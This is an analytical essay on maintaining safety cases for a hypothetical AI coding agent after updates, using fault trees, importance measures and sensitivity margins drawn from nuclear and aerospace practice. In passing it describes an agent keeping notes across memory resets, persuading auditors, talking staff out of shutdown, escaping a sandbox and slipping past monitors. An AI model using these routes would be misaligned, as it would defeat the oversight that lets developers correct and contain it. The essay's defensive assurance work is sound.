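Mylius proposes building the safety case in the same order. The claim that the system is safe rests on claims that each loss is prevented. Those rest on claims about hazards, control actions and scenarios, and finally on evidence that the safeguards are in place. An engineer who changes part of the system can find that part on the control map and follow the links to the claims that depend on it.

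His demonstration is close to the company's case. It analyses a language model agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to leak that company's code. One safeguard resets the agent's memory to stop it from building up a plan across tasks. Mylius identifies that the agent could get around this by making small changes to files it is allowed to edit, leaving notes that survive the reset.

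Suppose the company now gives the agent access to more files. The control map links this change to the agent's use of file storage, then to the notes that survive a reset, and then to hazards such as the agent sending sensitive data outside the company. A check based on version numbers would flag tests that list the file permissions as an input. It would probably miss a test of the memory reset, because few engineers would think to list file permissions as an input to that test.

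Mylius expects identifying the claims that need revision after a change to be straightforward. But he worked from a published scenario, and he recommends a trial on a real system with information from its developers. Such an analysis also takes time. In a pilot he cites on the reliability of Google's services, two engineers worked part-time for five months. That is longer than the gap between many model releases, though he expects much of an analysis to be reusable. None of these three proposals has yet been shown to trace an actual update to a frontier model in service.

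### Two changes to the coding agent

Suppose the company lets its agent install software packages from a public registry, an online library of ready-made code. A month later, it replaces the agent's model with one retrained from scratch. The table shows how these changes affect each item of evidence.

| Item of evidence | Inputs recorded for the result | Permission to install packages | Full retraining |
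|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Agent's weights and tools, replica network, scoring rule | Carries over, because the testers had already let the agent download packages | Rerun on the same replica |
| Containment red-team | Agent's weights, sandbox settings, the engineers' methods | Attack the new connection | Repeat the attacks in which the agent helped |
| Chain-of-thought monitor test | Agent's weights, monitor, planted cases | Add planted cases that involve packages | Rerun |
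| Action monitor test | Agent's weights and tools, monitor, planted cases | Rerun with cases that involve packages | Rerun |
| Response drill | Staff rota, shutdown tool, agent's working speed | Carries over if the shutdown tool also cuts the new connection | Carries over if the new agent works no faster |

A version check flags three items for the new permission. The capability evaluation and the action monitor test both list the agent's tools, and the containment result lists the sandbox settings, which the company had to change to open the connection. The engineers then correct the list of flagged items by removing those that don't belong and adding any the check missed. They remove the capability evaluation because the testers had already allowed downloads, and they record that reason.

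They also add two items that the software missed. It missed the chain-of-thought monitor test because nobody had listed the agent's tools as an input. None of the test's planted cases involves a malicious package, so the old miss rate still applies to the old kinds of attack but is little evidence about this new one. The drill needs a quick check, since a shutdown that leaves the registry connection open is incomplete. The action monitor has the most serious problem because it receives the command that installs a package but not the code inside.

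The engineers then trace the argument upward. The containment result supports the claim that the sandbox holds. The two monitor tests support the claim that at least one monitor will catch an attack, which supports the claim that the company will stop an attempt in time. Both lines lead to the top claim, so they mark that claim as well. The claim that the agent lacks the skill to cause a breach still stands. Since a breach requires all three failures, this claim might support the top claim on its own if its evidence is strong enough, but the arrows don't show how strong that evidence is.

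Retraining changes the agent's weights, which four of the five items list as an input. The fifth, the drill, depends on how fast the new agent works. Every claim in the safety case now rests on at least one item that someone has to redo or check.

### When tracing marks almost everything

Tracing can look pointless for a retrained model, because new weights affect every result about its behaviour. Past research partly supports this objection. *Safety Case Maintenance*, by Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, reviewed 26 approaches published from 2000 to 2020 for updating safety cases. By the paper's assessment, 17 of them can mark elements that a change has left intact. That was mostly an easier task, because engineers can often show that a change to one component of a conventional system does not affect another. Retraining can alter all of a neural network's weights at once, and nobody can yet show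 that it changed the agent's coding skill without changing its honesty.

Tracing still saves work, because much of a test can be reused even when its result no longer holds up. Retraining undermines the old score on the replica network, but the company still has the replica, the list of tasks and the scoring rule. If the replica took three months to build and a run takes three days, the company avoids repeating most of the work. Someone does have to confirm that the tests suit the new model, because planted cases modelled on the old agent's habits may look nothing like an attack by the new one.

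Evidence about unchanged infrastructure also remains valid. If the red team's engineers attacked the sandbox without the agent's help, their findings about its software still hold. Those findings may not be enough, since a more skilled agent might succeed where the engineers failed, but checking that doesn't require repeating their attacks.

The company can avoid more retesting by recording the property that a result depends on instead of a version number. The drill result depends on how much damage the agent can do before staff cut off its access, not on the agent's weights as such. If the recorded limit is "no more than 20 commands a minute", the company can measure the new agent's speed in an afternoon and keep the drill result. But the engineers may overlook a property that matters. In one of Mylius's scenarios, an agent persuades a human auditor to approve malicious work. If the new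 agent can talk staff out of shutting it down, a drill in which the agent stayed silent is misleading, however slowly the new agent works. Nobody has a short, reliable list of the properties that determine a monitor's miss rate, so for that result it is safer to record the exact version of the weights.

Full retraining is also the worst case for tracing. Most of the changes the company makes in a month are smaller, and for those, tracing is much better at separating the evidence a change affects from the evidence it doesn't, as it was for the package permission.

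After retraining, however, the company still has four results to redo, and tracing does not show which to redo first. Cârlan and colleagues found only two approaches that measure the size of a change's impact. One, SANESAM, uses sensitivity analysis, but it treats every change as a change in the failure rate of a hardware component.

In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose sorting claims after a change into valid, invalid and uncertain, then ranking the invalid and uncertain ones by how critical each is to safety and how much its evidence costs to replace. The cost estimates would be attached when the system is designed. So far they have built only the design-stage part of their framework, and illustrated it with a scenario in which a robot inspects a nuclear store.

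Such a ranking needs a measure of how critical each claim is, which a diagram of arrows doesn't provide. Suppose the company wants to release its retrained agent in two weeks. Each monitor test takes two days, but the red team needs three weeks to test the sandbox. An attack gets past the monitors only if both miss it, whereas a slow response by staff is enough to defeat both. The diagram shows only that each result supports the claims above it. To decide whether it can release the agent before the red team finishes, the company needs the fault tree's gates and probabilities, which show how much the chance of a breach depends on the sandbox.

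## Ranking evidence with fault tree importance measures

The red team won't finish testing the sandbox before the company wants to release its retrained coding agent. To see how much the missing result matters, the company assigns probabilities to the events in its fault tree. The failures at the bottom of the tree are called basic events, and each item of evidence supports the probability estimate for one of them. The estimates in the table are for the old agent, and all of the numbers are invented.

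| Basic event | Estimate | Evidence behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| B: the agent is capable of causing a severe breach | 0.1 | Capability evaluation |
| S: the sandbox fails to contain the agent | 0.02 | Containment red-team |
| F: staff respond too late | 0.05 | Response drill |
| D: the chain-of-thought monitor misses the attack | 0.1 | Chain-of-thought monitor test |
| E: the action monitor misses the attack | 0.2 | Action monitor test |

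The tree assumes that the agent attempts a severe unauthorised action. The top event, a breach, then happens if B AND S AND (F OR (D AND E)). Both monitors miss the attack with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the company fails to stop the attempt with probability 1 − (0.95 × 0.98) = 0.069. Multiplying that by 0.1 for capability and 0.02 for containment gives the probability that an attempt succeeds, 0.000138, or 1.38 in 10,000. The chance of a breach in a given year also depends on how often the agent tries.

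The calculation treats the failures as independent, which is doubtful if both monitors tend to miss the same attacks. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes this problem for agents built on the same model.

When an update invalidates an item of evidence, the company loses its reason for keeping the matching estimate low. The company put B at 0.1 because the old agent did badly against the replica network. Nobody has run that test on the new agent, so the company has to allow for a higher figure until someone does. The evidence most worth re-establishing is whichever item's loss could raise the chance of a breach the most.

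### Probabilities as beliefs

These probabilities express how strongly the company believes something, not how often it happens, so losing a test result raises the estimate even though the sandbox is no weaker. This is clearest for B, because the new agent either has the skill to cause a severe breach or lacks it. An estimate of 0.1 means the company is 90% confident that the agent lacks that skill. D looks more like a frequency because the monitor missed 10 of 100 planted attacks, but the company still has to judge how closely a real attack would resemble the planted ones.

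Nuclear engineers similarly describe an uncertain failure rate in a reactor's risk model with a spread of possible values. *RG 1.174*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide to judging changes to a plant, lets them read that spread as the analyst's "degree of belief" in each value, assuming that the risk model is correct. Engineers can draw on the failure records of similar pumps when estimating how often a pump fails, but the company has no record of agents breaking out of its sandbox, so one careful analyst might put B at 0.05 and another at 0.3. A ranking is only useful if it changes little between such estimates.

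### Minimal cut sets

A minimal cut set is a smallest set of basic events that together cause the top event. If any one of them doesn't happen, the rest are not enough. The company's tree has two minimal cut sets:

- {B, S, F}: a capable agent gets out of the sandbox and staff respond too late.
- {B, S, D, E}: a capable agent gets out of the sandbox and both monitors miss it.

The first has a probability of 1.0 in 10,000 and the second 0.4 in 10,000. Their sum, 1.4 in 10,000, is slightly higher than the true total of 1.38 in 10,000 because it double-counts cases in which both monitors miss the attack and staff would have been too slow anyway.

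The cut sets show a good deal about priorities even without the numbers. B and S appear in both, so the company could rule out a breach by ruling out either one. F appears without D or E, but D and E appear only together. The safety case diagram couldn't show this difference between the drill and the monitor tests.

### Three measures of importance

An importance measure is a number for how much one basic event matters to the top event. Let P be the probability of the top event and pᵢ the probability of basic event i. P(pᵢ = 1) is what P becomes if event i is certain, and P(pᵢ = 0) is what it becomes if event i is impossible. Engineers commonly use three measures:

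- **Birnbaum importance** is P(pᵢ = 1) − P(pᵢ = 0). How fast does the chance of the top event grow as this estimate grows?
- **Fussell-Vesely importance** is [P − P(pᵢ = 0)] / P. What share of the present risk would disappear if this failure could never happen?
- **Risk achievement worth (RAW)** is P(pᵢ = 1) / P. How many times larger would the risk be if this failure were certain?

If staff always responded too late (event F), an attempt would succeed whenever the agent was capable and the sandbox failed, which has a probability of 20 in 10,000. If they never responded too late, only the second cut set would remain, at 0.4 in 10,000. The Birnbaum importance of F is the difference, 19.6 in 10,000 or 0.00196. Its Fussell-Vesely importance is (1.38 − 0.4) / 1.38, or 0.71, and its RAW is 20 / 1.38, or 14.5.

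| Basic event | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | RAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| S: sandbox fails | 0.0069 | 1 | 50 |
| F: response too late | 0.00196 | 0.71 | 14.5 |
| B: agent is capable | 0.00138 | 1 | 10 |
| D: chain-of-thought monitor misses | 0.00038 | 0.28 | 3.5 |
| E: action monitor misses | 0.00019 | 0.28 | 2.1 |

The measures rank B differently. Fussell-Vesely importance ties it with S for first place because no breach can happen without both. RAW puts S far ahead, but mainly because the company's failure estimate for its sandbox is so low. For an event that appears in every cut set, RAW is one divided by the event's probability, so a safeguard with a failure estimate of 0.02 scores 50 and one with an estimate of 0.1 scores 10.

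Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) and RAW are also related through the event's probability, p. Laitonen and Niemelä show in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs* that RAW is approximately 1 + FV × (1/p − 1). For F, this gives 1 + 0.71 × 19, or about 14.5. Anyone who knows p and one of the two measures can therefore estimate the other without looking at the tree.

Two researchers at Finland's nuclear regulator prefer to pair an event's Birnbaum importance with its probability when a system changes. In their example, a system with a pump, a valve and a pipe in series fails about once in 100 demands, almost always because of the pump. Engineers add a second pump and valve in parallel with the first, and the failure probability drops to about 2 in 100,000. The pipe is unchanged, but its Fussell-Vesely importance jumps from 0.001 to 0.47 and its RAW from 99 to 47,400. Both measures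 rise because they are ratios to the total risk, which has shrunk. The pipe's Birnbaum importance stays at 1 because the system still fails whenever the pipe does.

A developer who compared RAW before and after an update could make the same mistake. If the developer installed a much better sandbox, the RAW of a sandbox failure would rise sharply even though the system had become safer.

### How nuclear plants use the measures

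*Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983), a report for the NRC, set out such measures. *Two Measures of Risk Importance and Their Application* (Vesely and Davis, 1985) proposed using them to decide where inspections, upgrades and reliability programmes would do the most good. Choosing which safety tests to repeat is much the same kind of problem.

NEI, the American nuclear industry's trade body, wrote a guideline in 2005 for sorting a plant's components by their importance to safety. A component is a candidate for the "safety-significant" group if it meets any of three criteria:

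- its Fussell-Vesely importance, summed over all the basic events that represent it, is above 0.005;
- the highest RAW among its own failures is above 2;
- the highest RAW among the common-cause failures it belongs to is above 20.

A common-cause failure disables several components at once. The third threshold is higher because losing two or more backup systems together does more harm than losing one.

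In NEI's worked example, a valve has six relevant failures, including sticking shut on its own and sticking shut together with its neighbours. None of the six has a Fussell-Vesely importance above 0.004, but they sum to 0.0108, more than twice the limit. The highest RAW among the valve's own failures is 1.7, below the limit of 2. A common-cause failure of all three valves in the group has a RAW of 54, so all three count as candidates. An engineer who checked each failure separately against the first two criteria would not have identified the valve as a candidate.

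If a component falls below all the thresholds, NEI has engineers recalculate its measures with different assumptions. For example, they raise every estimate of human error to its 95th percentile, a value they think the true error rate has only a 5% chance of exceeding. A panel of experts then reviews the result.

The thresholds themselves would be no use to the company, because all five of its basic events exceed both 0.005 and 2. In a tree with only five events, each accounts for a large share of the risk. The NRC Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000) questioned such cut-offs even for reactors. Plants used different values, and the committee considered the choice somewhat arbitrary, with no known relationship to a plant's total risk. It also warned that a group can matter when none of its members does individually,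 and that gaps in a risk model distort every measure derived from it.

An overly cautious estimate for one failure can also distort the measures by making other failures look less important. If a deliberately pessimistic flooding analysis dominates the total, NEI recommends calculating the measures twice, with and without the flooding. If the company had set F at 0.5 as a precaution, the Fussell-Vesely importance of D would have fallen from 0.28 to 0.02 and its RAW from 3.5 to 1.2, making the chain-of-thought monitor look almost irrelevant.

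Some plants had stopped using importance measures for this purpose and used Top Event Prevention Analysis instead, which starts from success paths, the combinations of working safeguards that prevent the accident. The committee cites two 1998 papers in which engineers used this method to choose which valves to test. The company's tree has four success paths: the agent lacks the skill, the sandbox holds, or staff respond in time to an alarm from either of the two monitors. The company could re-establish enough evidence to support two paths that share no safeguards, such as the sandbox and the action monitor with a prompt response, so that it has a second line of defence if the evidence for the first proves wrong.

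### Judging a change by the risk it adds

The committee preferred to judge a decision by its effect on total risk wherever engineers could calculate that effect. The NRC judges changes to a plant this way, mainly using core damage frequency, the expected yearly rate of accidents that damage the reactor core. It will consider a change that adds less than one in a million per reactor per year even if nobody has calculated the plant's total. If a change adds between one in a million and one in 100,000, the plant's owner has to show that the total is below one in 10,000. The NRC would not normally consider a larger increase. Its limits for large early releases of radioactivity are ten times stricter.

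These limits are approximate, and the NRC reviews a proposal more closely as it nears one of them. The figures don't apply to the coding agent, whose risk is per attempt and not per year, but the method is still useful. The NRC asks the owner to identify which parts of the risk model a change affects, much as the company traced the effects of its retraining, and then to recalculate the total. If the change doesn't correspond to anything in the model, the owner has to revise the model or assess the change in some other way. Giving the coding agent a web browser would be such a change, because no event in the tree represents an escape through the web.

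The NRC also says that a change should not seriously weaken any one layer of defence, even if the estimated total risk is acceptable. The owner can't rely on the risk model alone to show this, since the model may have missed something. By the same reasoning, the company shouldn't accept a useless monitor just because the new agent scored worse at hacking and the estimated total risk stayed the same.

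### Ranking the evidence after retraining

The risk a model update adds through a basic event is the event's Birnbaum importance multiplied by the plausible rise in its estimated probability. This is exact if only one estimate changes, because the top event's probability is linear in each basic event's probability.

Suppose the company has already rerun the action monitor test on its retrained agent and found the same miss rate. It has also confirmed that the new agent works no faster, so the drill result carries over. For each of the three remaining results, the company asks its engineers how high the estimate could reasonably go if the old evidence no longer counted. They say B could be as high as 0.5, because retraining may have made the agent much better at hacking. They say S could double, since the sandbox software is the same but the attacker may be better. They say D could rise to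 0.4, because the new agent may write its reasoning differently.

| Basic event | Old estimate | Plausible new estimate | Added risk, per 10,000 | Time to redo the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: agent is capable | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 3 days |
| S: sandbox fails | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.4 | 3 weeks |
| D: chain-of-thought monitor misses | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 2 days |

The capability evaluation ranks first by a wide margin, although B was only third by RAW and by Birnbaum importance. RAW would have put the sandbox first because it measures how much the risk would rise if the sandbox were certain to fail, but nobody thinks that retraining the agent has removed the sandbox. RAW would have put the drill second, although the drill's result still stands.

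Accounting for the time each task takes changes the order again. Per day of work, the capability evaluation resolves about 1.8 in 10,000 of possible added risk, the chain-of-thought monitor test about 0.6 in 10,000, and the red team's work less than 0.1 in 10,000. The company should therefore run the two short tests first, while the red team gets started.

The company should also recalculate after each result. If the capability evaluation comes back at 0.5, the Birnbaum importance of a sandbox failure becomes five times as large, and doubling S would add 6.9 in 10,000 instead of 1.4. The company can then estimate the risk of releasing the agent before the red team finishes. If both short tests match the old results, the chance that an attempt succeeds is between 1.4 and 2.8 in 10,000, depending on the sandbox. If the agent has become much more capable, the range is 6.9 to 13.8. Whether the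 company can accept either range depends on the limit it has set for the top event.

This method's weak point is the plausible rise, which is a judgement like the estimates themselves. The company could base it on how far each result moved in past updates. If it has no such history, it could follow NEI and use a 95th percentile. It shouldn't choose the new estimates after seeing the ranking, because it could then put the slowest test wherever it liked.

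### When several estimates rise together

Retraining could raise all three estimates at once. Adding the three separate effects to the original 1.38 gives 9.4 in 10,000. Putting the three new estimates into the tree together gives 0.5 × 0.04 × 0.126, or 25.2 in 10,000, which is almost three times as much.

The AND gate at the top of the tree causes the difference. B becomes five times as likely and S twice as likely. The chance that the company fails to stop the attempt rises from 0.069 to 0.126, a factor of 1.8. An AND gate multiplies these factors, so the total becomes about 18 times as large. A measure that changes one estimate at a time holds the others at their old, lower values, so it understates the effect of an update that weakens several layers of defence.

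The one-at-a-time ranking also understates some results more than others. In the bad case, the total is 25.2 in 10,000. A fresh result that confirmed its old estimate would lower that total by 20.2 for B, 12.6 for S or 11.4 for D. The order is the same as before, but the sandbox and the chain-of-thought monitor now look about nine or ten times as important as they did when the company considered them alone. The sandbox result is now worth more than 60% of the capability result, up from a quarter in the one-at-a-time ranking.

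The three rises may well be related after retraining, since an agent that has become better at hacking is probably also better at escaping from a sandbox. If they were unrelated, all three estimates would be unlikely to reach the top of their plausible ranges together, and the joint figure could be too pessimistic. A cautious developer would calculate both rankings for any update that changes the model's weights, and would be wary of skipping a test that looks minor only in the first.

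### Fault trees for frontier AI so far

Most work on AI risk models has tried to estimate harm to society, not to choose which tests to repeat. Probabilistic risk assessment, developed in the nuclear and aerospace industries, estimates the likelihood and severity of accidents, often with fault trees. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) guide an assessor from a system's capabilities to possible harms and then to a rating for each risk. They have built a workbook for this process. Because AI has little accident history, they recommend estimating likelihoods in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities.

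In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) break a cyberattack into steps, ask experts for a most likely value and a range for each step, and run simulations to combine the answers into an estimate of damage. They link the steps to benchmark scores, so that a new score can update the estimate. They also suggest using such models to find where further evaluations would have the greatest impact. This is close to ranking evidence after an update, though their aim is to estimate how much harm AI adds.

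In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) review fault trees alongside other classical methods. They argue that risk models should inform safety cases, and that a safety case cannot replace a risk model. They want developers to keep revising the models as evaluations, incidents and red-team results come in. Drawing on reliability engineering, Pan and colleagues similarly argue that evidence expires when the model, its data sources or its tools change, and that engineers should then retest the affected parts. They build on a different method, failure mode and effects analysis, which lists the ways each part can fail along with the causes, warning signs and controls.

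*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, found no consensus on what the state of the art is, although the EU's Code of Practice calls for state-of-the-art methods. The importance measures in the company's calculation have a track record with valves and pumps but not with language models. Nobody appears to have published a case in which a developer used them to choose what to retest after a model update. A developer may have done so privately, but there is no public record of how well such a ranking predicted which results would change.

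### The case against fault trees

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) considered fault trees for a scenario very like the company's, a coding agent at work inside an AI developer, but decided against them. A fault tree traces an accident back to parts that failed. They argue that an accident can also result from interactions between parts that all worked as designed. A fault tree also needs a clear triggering event, and a gradual loss of control may not have one.

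In their scenario, code reviewers judge each change on its own, and nobody is clearly responsible for the combined effect of many changes. An agent could loosen a company's access rules one reasonable-looking step at a time. No single step would be an attack, so no monitor would have failed to catch one. The company's tree begins with an attempt at a severe unauthorised action, so it omits this route.

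Carlucci and colleagues also doubt the numbers. They point out that loss of control has no established breakdown into measurable steps and no past catastrophe from which to calculate a rate. They consider tests of what models are inclined to do too immature to make up for this. They turned instead to methods including STPA, the analysis of control actions that Mylius used to trace changes through a safety case.

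Wisakanto and colleagues point out that engineers can break a power grid into components and combine the failure rates of its generators and transformers, but they can't do this with a neural network. An AI system can also fail in ways that the fault tree omits. Jackson and colleagues agree that classical risk assessment fits language models poorly, because it assumes that engineers can list in advance most of the ways a system can fail.

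These objections make a convincing case against using a fault tree to prove that an agent is safe. The figure of 1.38 in 10,000 covers two routes to a breach, and the true risk also includes any route the company overlooked. Any claim that the agent is safe enough would need a separate search for missing routes, and STPA is better suited to that search.

The objections are weaker against using a tree to decide which test to run first. The company already has five items of evidence and a deadline, so it will put the tests in some order with or without a tree. Its tree also treats the agent's skill as a single event rather than breaking down the neural network. The rest of the tree describes the sandbox, the monitors and the staff, which are separate parts that the company chose and arranged itself. The company assumes that the agent makes an attempt, so it doesn't have to estimate what the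 agent is inclined to do, but this assumption leaves out harm that builds up gradually. Murray and colleagues argue that building a risk model is valuable even before anyone adds numbers, and the company's two cut sets support this.

A rough tree can also settle some questions. Since B and S appear in every cut set, multiplying either estimate by a factor multiplies the whole risk by the same factor, whatever the other numbers are. To put the capability evaluation ahead of the red team's work, the company only has to believe that B could rise by a larger factor than S. The analysts who put B at 0.05 and 0.3 could still agree on that, and every estimate in the tree could be wrong by a factor of two or three without changing the order of the two tests.

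The order of the red team's work and the chain-of-thought monitor test is much less certain, because it depends on the drill's estimate of the chance of a late response. If that chance were 0.005 instead of 0.05, most of the remaining risk would come from attacks that both monitors miss. Raising D to 0.4 would then add 1.2 in 10,000, while doubling S would add only 0.5 in 10,000. An error this large in the drill's estimate would therefore have reversed the order of the two, even though the drill was the one result that the company decided not to redo.

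## Sensitivity analysis: how far an estimate can move before a claim fails

The company can't yet decide whether to release its retrained agent before the red team finishes, because it has set no limit for the top event. Suppose it sets the limit at a 5 in 10,000 chance that an attempt succeeds. The old agent's figure was 1.38 in 10,000, which left the estimates some room to rise. A basic event's safety margin is how far its probability can rise before the top event exceeds its limit. If an update could plausibly raise an estimate by more than its margin, the company needs a new result. Otherwise, the old result may still support the claim.

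### From a limit to a contract

Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat (2015), in *Using Sensitivity Analysis to Facilitate The Maintenance of Safety Cases*, set out SANESAM, a method for calculating margins and recording them in a safety case. It needs a fault tree with a probability for every basic event and a limit for the top event. Engineers then take four steps:

1. They find the minimal cut sets and raise one basic event's probability, holding the others fixed, until the top event reaches its limit. They divide the increase by the event's current probability and rank the events, with the smallest result first.
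2. They discuss the list with the system's developers, who pick the events most likely to change and add any that are missing.
3. They write a contract for each event on the final list.
4. They attach each contract to the matching claim in the safety case, alongside the version numbers that Jaradat, Graydon and Bate had proposed a year earlier.

For the coding agent, the chance that an attempt succeeds is B × 0.02 × 0.069, which reaches 5 in 10,000 when B is 0.36. The estimate of B can therefore rise by 0.26, which is 2.6 times its current value.

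A contract is a guarantee that holds under listed assumptions. The contract for B would guarantee that an attempt succeeds at most 5 times in 10,000, provided that:

- no other event becomes more likely;
- B is no higher than 0.36;
- B remains independent of the other events;
- the logic of the fault tree stays the same.

If an update raises B to 0.2, the contract holds and the maintainers only have to record the new figure, but if B rises to 0.4, the contract is broken and they have to reopen the claim.

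Jaradat and colleagues demonstrate the method on a hypothetical aircraft braking system from an aerospace standard. A two-channel control unit passes on the pilot's braking commands. It must lose those commands on fewer than 33 flights in a million, and the estimate from the fault tree is about 1.5. A part called the validity monitor has the smallest margin, because a false failure report from it is enough to cause the loss. The probability of such a report can rise from 0.8 to 32.3 in a million before the claim fails, an increase of 39 times its current value. The failure probability of the electronics in one channel can rise much further, from 0.015% to 14.5% per flight, an increase of 965 times, because the other channel would normally take over.

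The published contract for the validity monitor mistakenly allows the failure rate to increase "by" 32.3 in a million, when that figure is the new total. Taken literally, this would let the top event reach 33.8 in a million, just over the limit. It is safer for a contract to state the highest permitted value.

### When several estimates change together

Jaradat and Bate, in *Deriving Hierarchical Safety Contracts*, identify three limitations of the original method. It produces no contracts for intermediate events, such as the loss of a whole channel, allows only one event to change at a time, and does not account for the same event appearing in several places in a tree. The second limitation would affect the analysis of a new power supply, because engineers would fit it to both channels and two estimates would rise at once.

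Their extension divides the gap between the top event's current probability and its limit among all the events in the tree, working down from the top. Below an OR gate, each event gets a share in proportion to its current probability. Below an AND gate, the new maximums must multiply to the maximum for the event above. An event that appears twice keeps the lower of its two maximums. Each event's margin then allows for rises elsewhere, so engineers can write contracts at each level of the tree. If they already know what kind of change is coming, they can use a variant that divides the gap only among the events that change will affect.

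How far an estimate can move before the claim fails depends heavily on the method. A power supply in the braking system has a failure probability of 0.00675% per flight. That can rise to 14.5% if nothing else changes, to 0.13% if only the events affected by a new power supply share the gap, and to 0.032% if all events share it. The method also changes which events rank as most sensitive, even though the brakes are the same. Power supplies are among the least sensitive events when each estimate moves alone, but they come first when all events share the gap, while the validity monitor drops from first place to near the bottom.

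Jaradat and Bate (2017), in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Maintenance of Systems and Safety Cases*, then work through three possible replacements for both power supplies:

- A model that fails on 0.03% of flights stays within the contracts for the two channels. The argument stands, and the engineers may be able to reuse evidence, although they have to replace anything that describes the old part.
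- A model that fails on 0.5% of flights breaks those contracts, but unused margin elsewhere in the tree makes up for it. The argument still stands, though it may need new evidence.
- A model that fails on 0.6% of flights takes the top event to 39 in a million. The engineers need new evidence and a major change to the design.

Solving the tree directly shows that both power supplies could fail on up to about 0.55% of flights before the unit reached its limit. The variant for known changes allowed only 0.13%, because it assigned most of the gap to the switch-failure branch, which hardly needed it. A broken contract is therefore a reason to recalculate the whole tree, since the claim may still hold.

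After accepting a change, the engineers recalculate the remaining gap, divide it up again and update the contracts. Jaradat and Bate describe this as a first layer of impact analysis. It covers only changes that engineers can express as failure probabilities, and a case study to test it was still future work in 2017. *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime* proposes comparing the assumed failure rates with those observed in service. The company could make a similar comparison using the attacks it plants each week, with the monitor's margin as the alarm level.

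### The coding agent's margins

The table gives the highest value each estimate can take before the agent's attempts succeed more than 5 times in 10,000. The last column repeats what the engineers thought plausible after retraining, or the old figure where the company has already confirmed it.

| Basic event | Old estimate | Maximum if nothing else changes | Maximum if B is already 0.3 | Plausible after retraining |
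|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: agent is capable | 0.1 | 0.36 | – | 0.5 |
| S: sandbox fails | 0.02 | 0.072 | 0.024 | 0.04 |
| F: response too late | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.065 | 0.05 |
| D: chain-of-thought monitor misses | 0.1 | No maximum | 0.18 | 0.4 |
| E: action monitor misses | 0.2 | No maximum | 0.35 | 0.2 |

Only B could plausibly exceed its maximum by itself. An attempt would succeed 4.8 times in 10,000 if the chain-of-thought monitor missed every attack, and 2.9 times if the action monitor did, so neither failure alone would breach the limit. The chain-of-thought monitor test is still needed, because 4.8 is barely under the limit and assumes that the action monitor misses 20% of attacks. If it missed 22%, complete failure of the chain-of-thought monitor would breach the limit, and a test with 100 planted attacks can't distinguish 20% from 22%.

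Now suppose the company estimates B at 0.3 after the capability evaluation. That is within B's own margin, but it brings the chance of a successful attempt to 4.1 in 10,000, so the other estimates can rise only slightly before the claim fails. D can rise only to about 0.18, and the engineers consider 0.4 plausible, so the monitor test that looked dispensable is now necessary. S can rise only to 0.024, so the company also has to wait for the red team.

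The monitor test must now show that the miss rate is below the new maximum. If the monitor misses 10 of 100 planted attacks, the company can be 95% confident that the true miss rate on attacks of that kind is below about 16%, which is low enough. With 12 misses, the true rate could be as high as 19%, and the company would need a larger test or a better monitor.

Raising two estimates together can also breach the limit, even when each stays well within its own margin. If B stays at 0.1 but S rises to 0.04 and D to 0.4, an attempt succeeds 5.04 times in 10,000. A good result on the capability evaluation is therefore not quite enough for an early release. If the monitor test also confirms the old miss rate, B can be as high as 0.18 even with S at 0.04. The company could adopt these two conditions as its rule for releasing the agent before the red team finishes, if it trusts its engineers' judgement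 that retraining would at most double the chance of a sandbox failure.

Ranking events by their margin divided by their current estimate gives the same order as ranking them by Fussell-Vesely importance. This ratio equals (L/P − 1) / FV, where L is the limit, P is the top event's current probability and FV is the event's Fussell-Vesely importance. L and P are the same for every event, so only FV affects the order. B and S tie at 2.6, followed by F at 3.7. The margin does add a cut-off, which depends on the company's choice of L. With a limit of 4 in 10,000, D would have had a maximum of 0.79 from the start.

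Each margin also depends on every other estimate in the tree. If the true chance of a late response were 0.1 instead of 0.05, the maximum for B would fall from 0.36 to 0.21. The company should therefore be wary of carrying over any result that is only just within its margin.

### Ranking by confidence when there are no failure rates

Many claims in a safety case, such as the claim that the planted attacks resemble real ones, have no failure rate to measure. Safety engineers sometimes assign a level of confidence to such claims instead, then test how much the top claim depends on each one.

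Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, use two numbers for each item of evidence: x, the confidence that the item itself is correct, and v, how strongly it would support the claim if it were. If several items each support a claim independently, they combine them with a formula called a noisy-OR:

confidence = 1 − (1 − k) × (1 − x₁v₁) × … × (1 − xₙvₙ)

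Here k is the confidence the claim would have without any of the evidence. In the paper's example, engineers want to show that an algorithm is correct. They are 90% sure of their test records, but the tests give the claim only 17% support. They are 50% sure of a formal proof, which would fully establish the claim if it were right. With k at zero, confidence in the claim is 58%. Being certain of the test records would add less than one percentage point. Raising confidence in the proof to 75% would bring the total to 79%, so the engineers should have someone check the proof.

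A similar formula, the noisy-AND, applies when a claim needs all of its supports. Both formulas follow the branches of the argument, so neither shows when results in several branches depend on the same person or piece of equipment. Hobbs and colleagues became interested in this problem when someone found, after a safety case had been issued, that a piece of test equipment was out of calibration. They label each item of evidence with details such as who produced it, what equipment they used, and who approved it and when. A program then lowers confidence in everything that shares a suspect label and recalculates confidence in the top claim.

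They tried this on an invented safety case for a train control system, with 58 claims and 42 items of evidence. The program flagged a 29-page report that a reviewer called Jane Green had approved within three hours of receiving it. She had also approved almost all the other verification reports, and casting doubt on her approvals cut confidence in the top claim by 68%. At the coding-agent company, the equivalent might be a single engineer who wrote the planted attacks for both monitor tests.

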